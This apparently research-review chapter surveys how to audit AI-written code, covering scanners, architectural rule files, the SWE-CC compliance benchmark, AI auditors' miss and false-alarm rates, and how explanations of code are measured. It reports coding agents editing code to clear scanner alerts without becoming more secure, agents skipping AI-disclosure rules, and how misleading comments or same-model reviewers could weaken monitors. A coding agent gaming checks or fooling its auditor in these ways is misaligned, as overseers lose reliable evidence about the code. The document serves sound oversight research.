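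*SPLASH* (2026) points out that scanners are good at finding dangerous code, but that a missing check often leaves no pattern to match. If an agent omits the approval step, every remaining line of the refund function may look harmless. The shop could write a rule that no path may reach `bank.send` without first passing through the approval check, but a general-purpose scanner has no such rule because it has no information about the shop's policy. For the same reason, *Vibe Coding and Web Application Security* (2026) tested by hand whether users of AI-written web applications could change prices or open other people's records.

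Scanners also miss arithmetic faults. In *Broken by Default*, Blain and Noiseux (2026) used a solver to prove that 90 AI-written programs contained flaws, mostly calculations whose result could grow too large for the space reserved for it. Six scanners together flagged only two of the 90, both for a risky function elsewhere in the code, not the proven flaw. Blain and Noiseux founded the company behind a competing tool and tested older models, so this is weaker evidence than the studies above.

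A clean scan is even weaker evidence if an agent has revised its code to remove the scanner's alerts. Lunghi and colleagues tried four ways of passing alerts to each of the three models. On RiskyPy, all 12 combinations significantly increased the share of working programs with no alerts, but only two significantly increased the share that were both working and secure. The models also acted on alerts that were wrong for the task. BaxBench requires each application to accept connections from other computers, and Semgrep flags the setting that allows this. Although their instructions put the task first, the models removed the setting in 79 of 83 cases, which left the application unreachable.

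The shop could hide one check from its agents, but using a second scanner for this might add little. Bandit and Semgrep share many of their main rules, and on RiskyPy, alerts from both fell even when the agent saw alerts from only one. A test that attacks the running program would be more independent.

### Architectural rules that were broken when written

Many projects now contain instruction files for coding agents, such as `CLAUDE.md` or `AGENTS.md`, which the agent reads at the start of each session. Some of these files include dependency rules, which a reader might take as descriptions of the code. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (Ghimire and Damian, 2026) checked whether the code followed 184 such rules from 115 open-source projects.

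An AI model picked out the rules and translated each into lists of folders and forbidden imports, and one researcher reviewed every translation. An ordinary program then compared the code's imports with these lists, both when the rule was written and at a later date. It flagged 51 rules as broken on the day they were written. Human review confirmed 33 of these, or 18% of all the rules. In 26 of the 33 cases, all the offending imports were older than the project's first instruction file, so they could not have come from an agent ignoring the rule.

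Many of these rules seem to describe the design a team wants rather than the one it has. One project's file forbade importing a particular library into business code that already imported it 107 times. Another forbade a library that the team was "actively removing", and imports of it later fell from 132 to 74. An agent that reads only the first rule gets conflicting guidance from the rule and the surrounding code.

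In most of the checker's 18 unconfirmed cases, the translated rule didn't match what the rule's author meant, often because it left out an exception. Ghimire and Damian also examined 40 rules that the checker had passed and found missed breaches in five, so the true share of broken rules is probably above 18%.

If the shop turns on a dependency check in an old project, it may get a long list of existing breaches. It could record those and reject only changes that add new ones. Ghimire and Damian judged later changes the same way. Of 7,480 later changes to code covered by a rule, reviewers confirmed that 14 added a breach. The rate was 0.29% for changes with visible signs of agent help and 0.16% for the rest, but with so few breaches the difference could easily be due to chance.

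### SWE-CC and the agent's trajectory

Open-source projects often have rules like the shop's process rule, which requires a test and a disclosure of AI authorship with every change. METR found that maintainers rejected some working code because it ignored project standards. *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (Dang, Goh and colleagues, 2026) introduces SWE-CC, a benchmark that measures how often agents follow projects' rules. Its checkers inspect the finished contribution and the log of the agent's actions.

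Claude Opus 5 read the contributor documentation of 12 Python projects and extracted 1,759 rules, each with a condition and a required behaviour. The researchers removed rules that depended on human judgement or concerned work that an agent fixing a bug never does, such as publishing a release, which left 989. They then dropped recommendations, leaving 823 mandatory rules. Claude wrote a separate program to check each rule, and these programs averaged 43 lines.

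Each checker finds what its rule applies to, such as every commit (a saved set of changes) the agent made, and then decides whether the agent obeyed the rule. It can also report that the rule didn't apply or that the run contained too little evidence to tell. The checkers assess the agent only on code it wrote or changed, so old breaches like those in Ghimire and Damian's study don't count against it. None of the checkers uses an AI model, so the same run always gets the same result, and checking a run takes about a fifth of a second or less.

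The Django project requires every commit title to be in the past tense and end with a full stop. A program that checks this rule can easily detect the full stop. To check the tense, it accepts verbs that end in "-ed" and 118 irregular forms such as "made" and "wrote". On 3,661 commits, it agreed with a human reader 99.6% of the time. Thirteen of its 14 errors were violations it missed, in titles that began with "Fixed" and a ticket number but continued with a command such as "Add".

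Of the 823 checkers, 529 (64%) approximate their rule in a similar way, some much more loosely. For example, one project requires its reference list to include every function it plans to withdraw. The checker confirms that the agent edited the list, but not that it added the right name. Using only the 294 exact checkers gave similar results, changing compliance rates by at most 4.7 percentage points.

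Two software engineers independently reviewed a sample of 150 checkers and agreed on 94% of the verdicts. After weighting for project size, they accepted an estimated 87.2% of the checkers. Most of the faulty checkers applied a rule to too many cases. The researchers didn't correct or remove any checkers after this review, so about one in eight of the checkers used to produce the results is probably faulty. The projects' maintainers, who weren't among the reviewers, might also read some rules differently.

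The main experiment used 500 bug-fixing tasks, four AI models and two agent frameworks (software that lets a model edit files and run commands). Each combination ran twice, once with links to the project's rules and once with a file listing them, for 8,000 runs. Agents had to fix the bug, commit the change and write a pull request.

In the 4,000 runs with links, agents broke 43.1% of the applicable rules that the checkers could judge. They tried to open a rules page in only 28.9% of these runs and retrieved any of its text in 12.6%. With the file, they opened the list in 91.6% of runs, and compliance rose by about 9 percentage points. They still broke about a third of the rules, so failing to find the rules explains only some of the violations.

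Dang and colleagues also report that, in runs with links that solved the task, agents broke an average of 7.7 of the 22.6 rules that applied, or 34.1%. The 22.6 includes rules on which the checker reached no verdict, while the 43.1% leaves them out, so the lower percentage doesn't mean that successful agents followed the rules better. Across all runs with links, about 18 rules per run received a verdict, and 7.7 is about 43% of 18.

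In runs that solved the task, 50.3% of the breaches were visible only in the trajectory. For example, a project may require contributors to run the tests before they commit, but running them leaves no trace in the code. To check such rules, the shop would need to keep its agents' trajectories.

Rules on AI-assisted contributions, most of which concern disclosure, had the lowest compliance. Agents with links obeyed them 15% of the time in one framework and 21% in the other, and the file raised this only to 27% and 31%. The file raised compliance with rules on commits from about 60% to nearly 90%, and agents obeyed about 84% of rules on programming style even without it. The benchmark's counts imply that the AI-contribution rules produced about two fifths of all breaches in the runs with links. Excluding these rules would lower the 43.1% to about a third. Some of these breaches were unavoidable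 for an agent working alone. Eighteen checkers, most of them for AI-contribution rules, expect something that only a human contributor can honestly provide, such as a statement that a person has read and understood the change.

A high compliance rate can also mean that an agent did very little. In one example, a one-line commit with no pull-request text triggered six rules and met all six. A fuller submission, with a description and a release note, triggered 24 and met 23. If the shop rewards agents for the percentage alone, they may learn to leave out descriptions. Of the 823 rules, 304 went untested because they never applied in the 8,000 runs, mainly because the tasks were all bug fixes.

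Two related benchmarks take their rules from past code reviews instead of documentation, and inspect only the finished change. *SWE-Gate* (2026) turns reviewers' requests into tests for 303 tasks from 75 Python projects. Agents received these requirements in advance, yet 221 of their 644 working repairs (34%) failed to meet them. SWE-SHIELD, which Dang and colleagues include in their comparison of benchmarks, covers more requirements (1,787) but uses an AI model to judge whether the agent met them. An AI judge can apply rules that are hard to express as code, though it may give different verdicts on the same change. SWE-CC's rules are hard to reuse in other projects, since only 12 of the 823 resembled a rule from another project. For example, Django requires an issue number in commit messages, while Flask forbids one.

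### When the audit tool is wrong

Siboni and colleagues combined several kinds of check to audit their steel-mill programs. Gemini 2.5 Pro had written the programs to decide how much to thin a steel slab on each pass through the rollers, how long to wait between passes and how fast to roll. The audit had five layers:

- 29 checks of the program's structure, such as whether it could divide by zero
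- interval analysis of its outputs
- 11 rules from engineering practice, written as formal conditions
- a solver that tried to prove those rules for all valid inputs
- tests on 207 inputs, mainly for whatever the solver couldn't prove

The whole audit typically took 0.05 seconds per program. The solver proved that all 174 programs followed three safety rules, including that no pass would make a slab thinner than its target.

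An earlier version of the audit had also proved a rule that many of the programs may not obey. The rule, which was a warning-level rule separate from the three safety rules, was that a thicker slab must never get a smaller reduction if everything else is equal. The audit tool translated each program into logic for the solver, and when it couldn't translate a line that changed a variable, it kept the variable's old value. It therefore treated the reduction in the best-performing program as always zero, which satisfies the rule. That program would actually thin a 7.00 mm slab by 2.0 mm but a 7.05 mm slab by only 0.7 mm.

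The fault produced unfounded proofs for 63 programs and unfounded counterexamples for another 45. After the researchers fixed it, the tool could neither prove nor refute the rule for any program, so only the tests could check it. The tests found violations in 13 programs but missed the one in the best program. For another rule, the tool had compared a formula with itself instead of examining the program, so it reported a proof for all 174 programs. The corrected version proved the rule for 98. Mistakes in the test inputs had also caused false alarms for 22 programs.

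The researchers found these faults when they ran the audit on the whole collection, and they added tests of the translator afterwards. A team can look for such faults earlier by testing each checker on a program known to break the rule. The SWE-CC researchers did this for most of their checkers, and also tested them on an example that obeyed the rule and one to which it didn't apply.

Even the corrected audit missed a serious defect in the best program, because no rule covered it. The program failed to finish five of 42 unfamiliar jobs in simulation. In one, the slab was 5.400015 mm thick and had to be reduced to 2 mm, but the largest reduction allowed was 3.4 mm. The required reduction exceeded that limit by 0.000015 mm, so the program didn't make its final cut. It requested a 0.5 mm reduction instead, which the simulated mill ignored because the minimum was 1 mm. The program repeated this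 request until the simulation ended, without ever breaking a safety rule. Siboni and colleagues suggest a one-line rule that would have exposed the defect: if at least 1 mm remains to be removed and a 1 mm cut is allowed, the program must cut at least 1 mm.

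## Evidence from AI models used as auditors

Unlike a scanner, a language model can read the shop's refund policy along with the code and look for breaches that nobody has described with a pattern or formula. Its answer may be wrong, so the answer's value depends on how often the model misses breaches or raises false alarms.

### What the auditor receives and returns

In the simplest arrangement, the model receives the changed lines and a question, such as whether the change obeys the card-number rule. Anthropic's *Code Review*, the documentation for a commercial service built on Claude models, describes a more elaborate arrangement in which several agents read the change alongside the rest of the codebase, each looking for a different class of problem. The service checks their findings against what the code does to remove false alarms, then posts each remaining finding next to the relevant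 line, with a severity and a reason. It never blocks a merge itself, but a team can write a script that does so when the service reports a serious finding.

Teams write their own rules for the service in plain language, such as "every new API route needs an integration test". They can also require evidence, such as a file and line number for any claim about behaviour. According to the documentation, a long rules file weakens the effect of the most important rules.

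AI auditors work much better when they have access to the whole codebase. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025), which describes OpenAI's work on an automated reviewer, reports that GPT-5 found many serious problems when given only the changed lines, but also raised many false alarms. When it could read the whole repository and run code, it found more of the serious problems and raised fewer false alarms. For example, a change that deletes the approval check from the refund function looks like a breach unless the auditor can see that the payment module now does the same check.

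### A rule that says "where appropriate"

Suppose the shop's approval rule said that a refund above 200 euros needs a manager's approval "where appropriate", recorded before payment. Neither a proof tool nor a test can check code against this rule until somebody defines "appropriate". A language model can try to apply it anyway, because it can read the staff handbook, past decisions and the code around the change.

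An agent might submit a change that skips manager approval for large refunds when the shop cancelled the order. If the handbook explains that managers approve these refunds to stop staff from being too generous, the auditor could reasonably pass the change, since the customer is getting back the full price of goods that never arrived. It could flag a similar change that skips approval for customers who spend a lot, because staff still decide how much to refund those customers.

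But the auditor has then interpreted the policy without authorisation, and might interpret it differently next time. It is safer to have the auditor report the case as unclear and quote the unclear words. The finance director can then decide, and the shop can add the decision to the policy as an exact rule that a test can check.

### Rules first, then code

In *LLM-Based Static Verification of Code Against Natural-Language Requirements*, Zhou, Towey and Chen (2026) describe an audit that separates vague wording from the rules before anyone looks at the code. They worked on the security of in-car WiFi software at the carmaker NIO, with two agents based on Claude Opus 4.6.

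The first agent, ruleMiner, reads the requirements sentence by sentence and keeps only obligations that evidence could show were broken. Statements that use words such as "random", "strong" and "instantly" become rules only if those words can be tied to something measurable. The agent lists contradictory, ambiguous or incomplete statements separately as issues, and would probably include statements qualified by "where appropriate".

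ruleMiner didn't extract the same rules every time, even at the model's most repeatable setting, so the researchers ran it up to three times and merged the results. If each run had an independent 80% chance of finding a particular rule, three runs would find it 99.2% of the time. Merging doesn't help with a rule that the model misses on every run. The researchers merged only the extracted rules, not the results of the code audit.

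The second agent, codeAuditor, turns each rule into specific points to check, such as a minimum length or a forbidden value, and searches for evidence across the code and its configuration. A comment or a function name that suggests compliance is not enough for a pass. For prohibitions, the agent looks for a way the forbidden behaviour could happen, rather than reporting a breach just because related code exists.

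ruleMiner reported 75 issues in 222 requirement items. One password requirement asked for capital letters, small letters, digits and special characters, then gave an example that didn't meet those conditions. Nobody had noticed for more than a year. Another said that the WiFi hotspot must switch off when the system was "not in use", without defining this precisely. codeAuditor found that the software checked only some local signs of inactivity, which the researchers attribute to the requirement rather than the code.

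The code had already passed its earlier tests, but the audit produced eight findings marked "fail" or "unknown". People inspected some of them and found no false alarms, and the developers fixed one high-priority bug. Even if all eight had been inspected and found correct, the true share of false alarms could still be as high as 31%, by the same reasoning that bounds a failure rate after a series of passed tests. Zhou and colleagues also report that the method could verify more than half of the requirements that previously only testing could evaluate. They didn't measure how many rules or breaches the agents missed, so the study supports reading the auditor's findings but gives little reason to trust that the code follows a rule when the auditor marks it as passed.

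### OpenAI's reviewer

By October 2025, OpenAI's reviewer was handling more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside the company, as well as every pull request inside it. Trębacz and colleagues deliberately let it miss some problems in exchange for fewer false alarms, because developers stop using a tool that wastes their time. They weigh the value of reporting a finding as follows:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

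Suppose a correct finding saves an hour, checking any finding takes five minutes, and a false alarm wastes ten more. If p is the chance that a finding is correct, the finding is worth reporting when 60p − 5 − 10(1 − p) > 0, or when p is above about 21%. For a card-number leak that would take 100 hours to deal with, the threshold drops to 0.25%. A threshold that suits ordinary bugs may therefore be much too high for a rule the shop must not break.

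The reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Authors changed their code after 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of the comments on human-written pull requests. Code changes are only a rough measure of how useful the comments were, since an author may ignore a correct comment or act on a wrong one. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that engineers marked less than 1% of findings as incorrect, but this measure is also rough because it misses false alarms that engineers ignored without marking.

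Codex and the reviewer use the same underlying model. In a test on problems that people had already identified, the reviewer found a smaller share in Codex-written code than in human-written code. The gap widened when the reviewer had less time to think. Trębacz and colleagues warn teams not to treat a clean review as a guarantee.

### How often auditors are wrong

Measuring misses and false alarms requires code already known to be correct or faulty. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, used more than 700 pairs of short programs, with one correct and one faulty program in each pair, and asked five models whether each program met its written requirement. On one of the three benchmarks, GPT-4o rejected 26.2% of the correct programs when it had to answer only yes or no. When it also had to explain its answer and propose a fix, it rejected 73.2%. Across all five models,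 48.2% of the explanations for wrong rejections were claims of a logic error, often without giving an input that would show it, and 14.1% were based on a requirement that the models had invented.

Much of this tendency disappeared when *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) repeated the experiment in November 2026 with six newer models. When asked for an explanation and a fix, these models rejected 20.3% of the programs originally labelled correct, against an average of 60.7% in the original results. Many of those labels were also wrong. The test code for one benchmark defined its checks but never ran them, and Farrag later found faults in 79 more programs that had passed an audit of the labels. With corrected labels, the models rejected 3.7% of correct programs and accepted 1.0% of faulty ones when they gave only a verdict. When they also gave an explanation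 and a fix, they rejected 5.9% of correct programs and accepted 0.8% of faulty ones.

Farrag searched for hidden faults only in programs that a model had rejected, so a faulty program that every model accepted would still count as correct. The true miss rate may therefore be higher than the reported rate.

Newer models still reject correct code when the problem is hard. *Beyond the Verdict* (2026) tested models on solutions to programming-contest problems. On easy problems, Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 94% of the correct solutions and GPT-5.5 accepted 97%. On hard problems, those rates fell to 68% and 80%, and 8–9% of the solutions the models accepted were wrong.

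Changes to real software are harder still to judge. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, had models judge coding agents' solutions to 250 problems from SWE-bench Verified. The judges saw only the changed lines and could not run anything. GPT-6 Sol accepted a median of 40.0% of the changes that failed the benchmark's tests and rejected 22.2% of those that passed. Gemini 3.5 Flash accepted 65.7% of the failing changes and rejected 9.6% of the passing ones. Some of the failing changes they accepted may be correct, because OpenAI's audit found that some of the benchmark's tests reject valid solutions. The judges missed more failures when the coding agent was more capable, perhaps because a strong agent's mistakes look more plausible.

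Missing context explains some of these errors. In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025), 32% of the wrong acceptances occurred because the model didn't know about other code that a correct solution had to use. Another 37% occurred because the model failed to notice faulty behaviour.

Results on planted faults can also overstate how well a model audits real code. Kumar, Bararia and Raj (2026), in *Bigger Isn't Always Better*, found that Claude Haiku 4.5 did very well on small changes with planted bugs and very badly on real pull requests. The answer key for the real pull requests came automatically from later fixes, so it may have counted some valid findings as wrong. On 50 other pull requests, for which people chose the answers, Haiku found 41% of the listed problems, and 33% of its findings matched a listed problem.

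Gushchin (2026), in *Introduce Sashiko (agentic review of Linux kernel changes)*, reports results from a much larger codebase, the Linux kernel. An AI reviewer found 53% of 1,000 recent bugs that human reviewers had missed. Gushchin didn't have a comparable figure for false alarms, and the project's maintainers disagree about how to count them. According to *What's Actually in a Sashiko Review?* (2026), one maintainer pointed to a hit rate of about 60%, and another replied that this was the rate per review, not per comment. If ten reviews contain three comments each, and six of the reviews each identify one real bug, the hit rate is 60% per review but 20% per comment.

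Few studies test auditors on a written policy rather than a description of what the code should do. In *How Compliant Are GitHub Actions Workflows?* (2026), small open models compared projects' automation files with a checklist. When the models answered that a file met a criterion, they were right at most 32% of the time. Stronger models would probably do better, but the result is a reason to test an auditor on the shop's own rules before relying on it.

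### What a flag and a pass are worth

Even an auditor with reasonable error rates can produce mostly false alarms, because most changes don't break any rule. Suppose 5% of changes break a rule, and the auditor catches 80% of these breaches and flags 10% of the clean changes. Out of 1,000 changes:

- 50 break a rule. The auditor flags 40 and misses 10.
- 950 are clean. The auditor flags 95 and passes 855.

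The auditor flags 135 of the 1,000 changes, and 40 of those (about 30%) break a rule. It passes the other 865, of which 10 (about 1.2%) break a rule. A change had a 5% chance of breaking a rule before the audit, so a pass cuts the risk by about three quarters. People have 135 changes to read instead of 1,000.

The results depend heavily on how common breaches are. If only 0.5% of changes break a rule, the same auditor flags four real breaches and about 100 clean changes, so about 4% of its flags are correct. People who find that 24 out of 25 flags are false alarms may stop reading them carefully.

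The error rates matter just as much. If 5% of changes break a rule, then with the rates Farrag measured for verdicts alone, about 58% of flags would be correct and 0.05% of passed changes would break a rule. With GPT-6 Sol's median rates from Li's study, those figures would be about 12% and 2.6%. The shop's changes are probably more like those in Li's study than Farrag's short programs, but an auditor that can read the repository and run code should do better than Li's judges.

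The shop can also test some flags automatically. Jin and Chen had the model propose a fix with each rejection, then ran the original program and the fixed one on the same inputs. They withdrew the flag if both programs passed the tests and behaved identically, because the fix had then changed nothing that mattered. On one benchmark, this and similar checks cut wrong rejections from 54.8% to 16.3%. The method can withdraw a correct flag if none of the tests triggers the fault.

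### Adding a second auditor

Using two auditors, and flagging a change if either objects, could catch some of the ten missed breaches. If the auditors' errors are independent, the chance that both miss a breach is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, so about two of the 50 would get through. False alarms would also increase, with the chance that at least one auditor flags a clean change rising from 10% to 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19%.

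| Arrangement | Breaches caught, of 50 | Clean changes flagged, of 950 | Flags that are real | Passed changes that break a rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One auditor | 40 | 95 | 30% | 1.2% |
| Two auditors, independent errors | 48 | about 181 | 21% | 0.3% |
| Two auditors, same misses, independent false alarms | 40 | about 181 | 18% | 1.3% |

If both auditors miss the same ten breaches, the second one adds only false alarms. Fewer clean changes then pass, so the share of passed changes that break a rule rises slightly.

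Real auditors probably fall between these extremes. If each of two auditors misses a fraction q of breaches and the correlation between their misses is ρ, the chance that both miss a given breach is q² + ρq(1 − q). With q at 0.2 and ρ at 0.39, this is about 10%, so about five of the 50 breaches get through, compared with two if the misses were uncorrelated.

The 0.39 correlation comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), which tested nine models from seven families on judging whether one sentence follows from another. By the earlier formula for correlated tests, the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. Their majority vote was barely more accurate than the best single model. The task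 didn't involve code, and people often disagreed about the answers, so the correlation between code auditors could be quite different.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), cited by Song (2026) in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, analyzed more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. The paper also found that a model used as a judge marks a wrong answer as right when it would have made the same mistake, especially if the answer came from a related model. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with another kind of AI judge on written scoring criteria and found that both tended to make the same errors. Using stronger language models didn't remove the overlap.

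An AI auditor is particularly prone to repeating the coding agent's mistakes when both are the same model, much as tests can copy the mistakes of the code they are meant to check. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) cites a study of AI-written hardware designs in which a model that reviewed its own work repeated its original errors.

Song tested whether having a different model review AI-written work catches more errors, using 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts with 150 planted errors. Two fresh reviews by the model that wrote the material found 42.7% of the errors. Replacing one of these with a review by GPT-5.4 raised this to 56.7%. But the mixed pair didn't do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from using a stronger reviewer rather than a different one. Choosing the best available auditor may matter as much as choosing one from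 another company.

### Coverage, cost and persuasion

The main argument for AI audit is that a model can check every change against every written rule, including rules too vague for a formal checker, without anyone writing a specification first. Anthropic says a review costs $15 to $25 and takes 20 minutes on average. At $20 each, auditing the 1,000 changes in the example would cost $20,000, or $500 for each of the 40 breaches caught, plus the time people spend reading flags. That is cheap if a breach would leak card numbers, but for a rule about the format of commit titles, a model can write a short program once that checks every title for almost no money.

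Running the code first can make an audit cheaper and more accurate. *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (2026) describes FALCON, which attacks AI-written programs and examines what happens. On a benchmark of 119 security tasks, its fixed checks missed 2.62% of the insecure behaviour, and adding an AI judge cut this to 0.17%. With GPT-5.2 as the judge, the full system cost about 9 cents per example, compared with $1.23 when the model judged the source code instead.

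The main argument against relying on AI audit is that a pass doesn't guarantee the code follows the rules. Unlike a fixed checker, an AI auditor may change its answer between runs, and Li's results suggest that the auditor's miss rate can rise when a team upgrades its coding agent. The team would have to keep measuring that rate, for example by planting known breaches in copies of real changes. If the auditor caught 40 out of 50, the true catch rate for such breaches could be from about 67% to 89%, and real breaches may be harder to spot than planted ones.

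An auditor may also believe what the author says about the code. A comment such as "approval already checked upstream", or an explanation from the agent that wrote the code, could persuade the auditor to pass a refund function that never checks approval. Farrag cites research showing that models' verdicts on code are affected by surface features that shouldn't matter. However, Li randomly showed judges the coding agent's closing message and found no sign that it made them accept more failing changes. None of these studies shows how an auditor would perform against an author deliberately trying to deceive it.

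The shop could remove all comments before the audit, but some may explain why an exception is appropriate. It could instead audit each change with and without its comments and have a person read any change that passes only with the comments.

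## Evidence from explanations: how explainability of generated code is defined and measured

Comments can mislead an AI auditor, but comments and summaries may be the only parts of a change that a manager who can't read code can understand. Code is explainable to the extent that a person can learn what it does and why from the code and whatever accompanies it. Explainability covers at least four properties, and code can have one without another.

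Suppose an agent writes this version of the refund function:

```
# Implements: approval rule
def pay_refund(order, amount):
    if amount > 200 and not order.approved:
        return "waiting for approval"
    bank.send(order.card_number, amount)
    log.info(f"refund {order.id}: {amount}")
```

It adds a summary: "The function holds large refunds until a manager approves them and pays smaller ones at once, so most customers don't have to wait."

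Readability is how easily a person can follow the code itself. This function is short and uses ordinary words as names, so most programmers could read it in under a minute.

Traceability means that a person can find the requirement behind each part of the code. The comment on the first line provides such a link.

An explanation is accurate if the code does what the explanation describes. This summary is inaccurate because the shop's software sets `order.approved` as soon as a manager approves any refund on the order. Once a manager has approved a 300-euro refund, the function will pay another 250 euros on the same order without further approval, which breaks the approval rule.

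An explanation is faithful if it gives the real reason the agent wrote the code that way. An unfaithful explanation might be that the agent added the `order.approved` check because the policy requires approval, when it had copied the line from older code and would have written the same thing under a different policy.

This function is readable and traceable, but its summary is wrong. A 600-line function with meaningless variable names could have an accurate summary. Code can have all four properties and still break the rule. If the summary said that one approval covers every later refund on the order, and the agent's log showed where that idea came from, the shop would still pay out 250 euros without approval.

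### Measuring readability

Complexity scores are the easiest measures of readability to obtain, because a tool calculates them from the code. Cyclomatic complexity counts the decision points in a function and adds one. The refund function scores 2, or 3 if the tool counts the `and` separately. Replacing every variable name with a random letter wouldn't change the score, and neither would correcting the function so that it checks the approval of each refund.

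Tools that grade code quality apply hundreds of rules but can still miss serious problems. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Code*, Szych and Schwerk (2026) had three older models each write three versions of a program that builds an evolutionary tree from DNA sequences. SonarQube, a popular quality checker, gave all nine programs its top grade for security, reliability and maintainability, but only two ran without corrections. Even after a developer fixed the simple errors, no program passed more than five of the seven tests, though unclear prompts may explain two tests that every program failed.

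Another approach is to ask programmers. Szych and Schwerk asked ten developers to rate one program from each model by agreeing or disagreeing with 14 statements, for example that names reflect their purpose, that comments help the reader understand the code faster, and that the code would be easy to test. The developers also said which program they would rather work with. Six chose the less correct program, Claude Opus 4's, which had passed two tests, and four chose DeepSeek's, which had passed five. With only ten people, this split could easily be chance.

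Comprehension tests measure understanding more directly than ratings do. The tester shows people code, asks what it does or whether it meets a requirement, and records their accuracy and time. The results depend on who takes the test, since a team's own developers may understand code that would confuse a newcomer. Time is also hard to interpret, because people may answer slowly when the code is confusing or when they are reading carefully. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) asked programmers to judge assertions, which are lines that check a condition when the program runs. Those who correctly rejected a faulty assertion took 123 seconds on average, while those who wrongly accepted one took 97. Complexity scores didn't explain why people did worse on the faulty assertions.

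### Measuring links to requirements

*R2Code* (2026) describes requirements-to-code traceability as keeping explicit links between requirements, design documents, source code and tests. Teams often fail to record these links, so someone has to search for the code that probably implements a given requirement. R2Code uses an AI model for this search, but the links it recovers are still guesses.

*ReqToCode* (2026) proposes a stricter system in which each requirement becomes an element of the program. Code that doesn't refer to a valid requirement fails to build, whether a person or an AI model wrote it.

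The usual measure is coverage, the share of requirements linked to code. If a requirement has no link, the agent may have forgotten it. *TraceDev* (2026) gives an example in which an AI system's code appeared to follow the main steps of a task but left out some requirements. A team can also calculate the share of code linked to a requirement, which helps it find features nobody asked for.

Coverage doesn't show that the linked code is right. The refund function has a link to the approval rule and breaks it.

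Coverage can also be low for code that conforms. A function that obeys the card-number rule may contain no line that implements it, because the rule only forbids something. The same is true of the nationality rule if the function never reads the customer's nationality. The process rule isn't about the finished code. A conforming refund function might therefore have code for only two of the shop's five rules. The shop could link the other three to the tests, scans or log checks that cover them.

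### Measuring whether an explanation is accurate

For a long time, researchers graded summaries of code by how closely their wording matched a developer's summary of the same code. An inaccurate summary could therefore score higher than an accurate one. Suppose the developer wrote "pays the refund only if a manager approved it before payment". A summary that replaces "before" with "after" shares ten of the eleven words but describes a breach of the rule, while "Blocks payouts that lack prior sign-off" is accurate but shares none of them.

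Dristi and Dwyer (2026), in *SONAR*, tested how useful such scores are. They gave AI models only a summary of a function and asked for a faster version that still worked. BLEU, a well-known measure of word overlap, had a correlation of just 0.07 with success. *Identifying Inaccurate Descriptions in LLM-generated Code Comments via Test Execution* (2024) had found little or no relationship between existing measures and the accuracy of AI-written comments.

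Other measures compare meaning instead of words and can give a very different impression of the same text. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) compared pull-request descriptions with their code changes. Agents' descriptions averaged 0.94 on a measure of meaning and 0.12 on a measure of shared words. Human descriptions averaged 0.93 and 0.10, so neither measure separated the two groups by much.

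An AI model can also grade the summary. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* found that GPT-4-turbo agreed fairly well with people about the quality of summaries. Dristi and Dwyer set a harder test, using 84 pairs of summaries for which two people agreed on the more correct description of the code. Claude Opus 4.8 gave the better summary a higher score in 60% of the pairs, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 51%. Ties apparently counted as failures, so the models may not have been quite as close to guessing as these numbers suggest.

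### Predicting behaviour from the explanation

If an explanation is accurate and detailed enough, a reader should be able to use it to predict what the code will do. Researchers call this simulatability, and mostly use it to study explanations of AI models' answers. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) describes two versions. In forward simulation, the reader gets an input and an explanation and predicts the output. In counterfactual simulation, the reader sees one input with its output and explanation, then predicts the output for a changed input.

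For the refund function, a tester could give someone the agent's summary without the code and ask about four requests:

| Request | Prediction from the summary | What the function does |
|---|---|---|
| 80 euros, no approval | Pays | Pays |
| 250 euros, no approval | Holds | Holds |
| 200 euros, no approval | Unclear | Pays |
| 250 euros, after approval of an earlier refund on the same order | Holds | Pays |

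The summary reads well, but a reader relying on it would predict the right answer for only two of the four requests. A reader with only the shop's policy would probably get the first three right, so the summary is less useful than no explanation. A test should therefore measure how much an explanation improves a reader's predictions over unaided guesses.

A plainer summary would pass, because it gives the right answer for all four requests: "If the amount is above 200 euros and no manager has approved any refund on this order, the function stops without paying. Otherwise it pays." Anyone who compares this summary with the policy can also see the fault.

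*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) found something similar with explanations of models' answers to questions. Having an AI model rewrite the explanations more fluently didn't necessarily make them more useful for prediction, but plain sentences built from a template helped considerably more.

The result of the prediction test depends on which requests the tester chooses. Without the fourth request, the inaccurate summary would have seemed merely vague. Using an AI model as the reader makes the test cheaper, but *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* warns that such a model can make predictions without using the explanation. For example, it might predict what the function does from the name `pay_refund`, and the tester would wrongly credit the summary.

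### Regenerating the code

Another test is to have an AI model write the code again from its description and compare the two versions. *Unsupervised Evaluation of Code LLMs with Round-Trip Correctness* (2024) used this test to evaluate AI models, and Dristi and Dwyer adapted it to evaluate summaries. Their system gives a model the summary, the function's name and its input types, and the model writes a new function. The system then runs both functions on many automatically generated inputs. The score is the share of inputs for which the outputs are identical.

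In 96% of the 84 pairs, the summary that people had judged more correct also scored higher on this measure. Both judges were study authors, and the functions were fairly small pieces of Python, so the method may work less well on ordinary software. The scores also suggest that AI-written summaries of such code are usually correct. Functions regenerated from Gemini 2.5 Flash's summaries matched the originals on an average of 88% of inputs, though the same model also regenerated the functions.

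A model working from the agent's summary of the refund function would probably write code that checks whether a manager approved the particular refund. The two versions would disagree about the second large refund. But if only one test input in 500 was a request of that kind, and the model guessed the 200-euro threshold, the summary would still score 99.8%.

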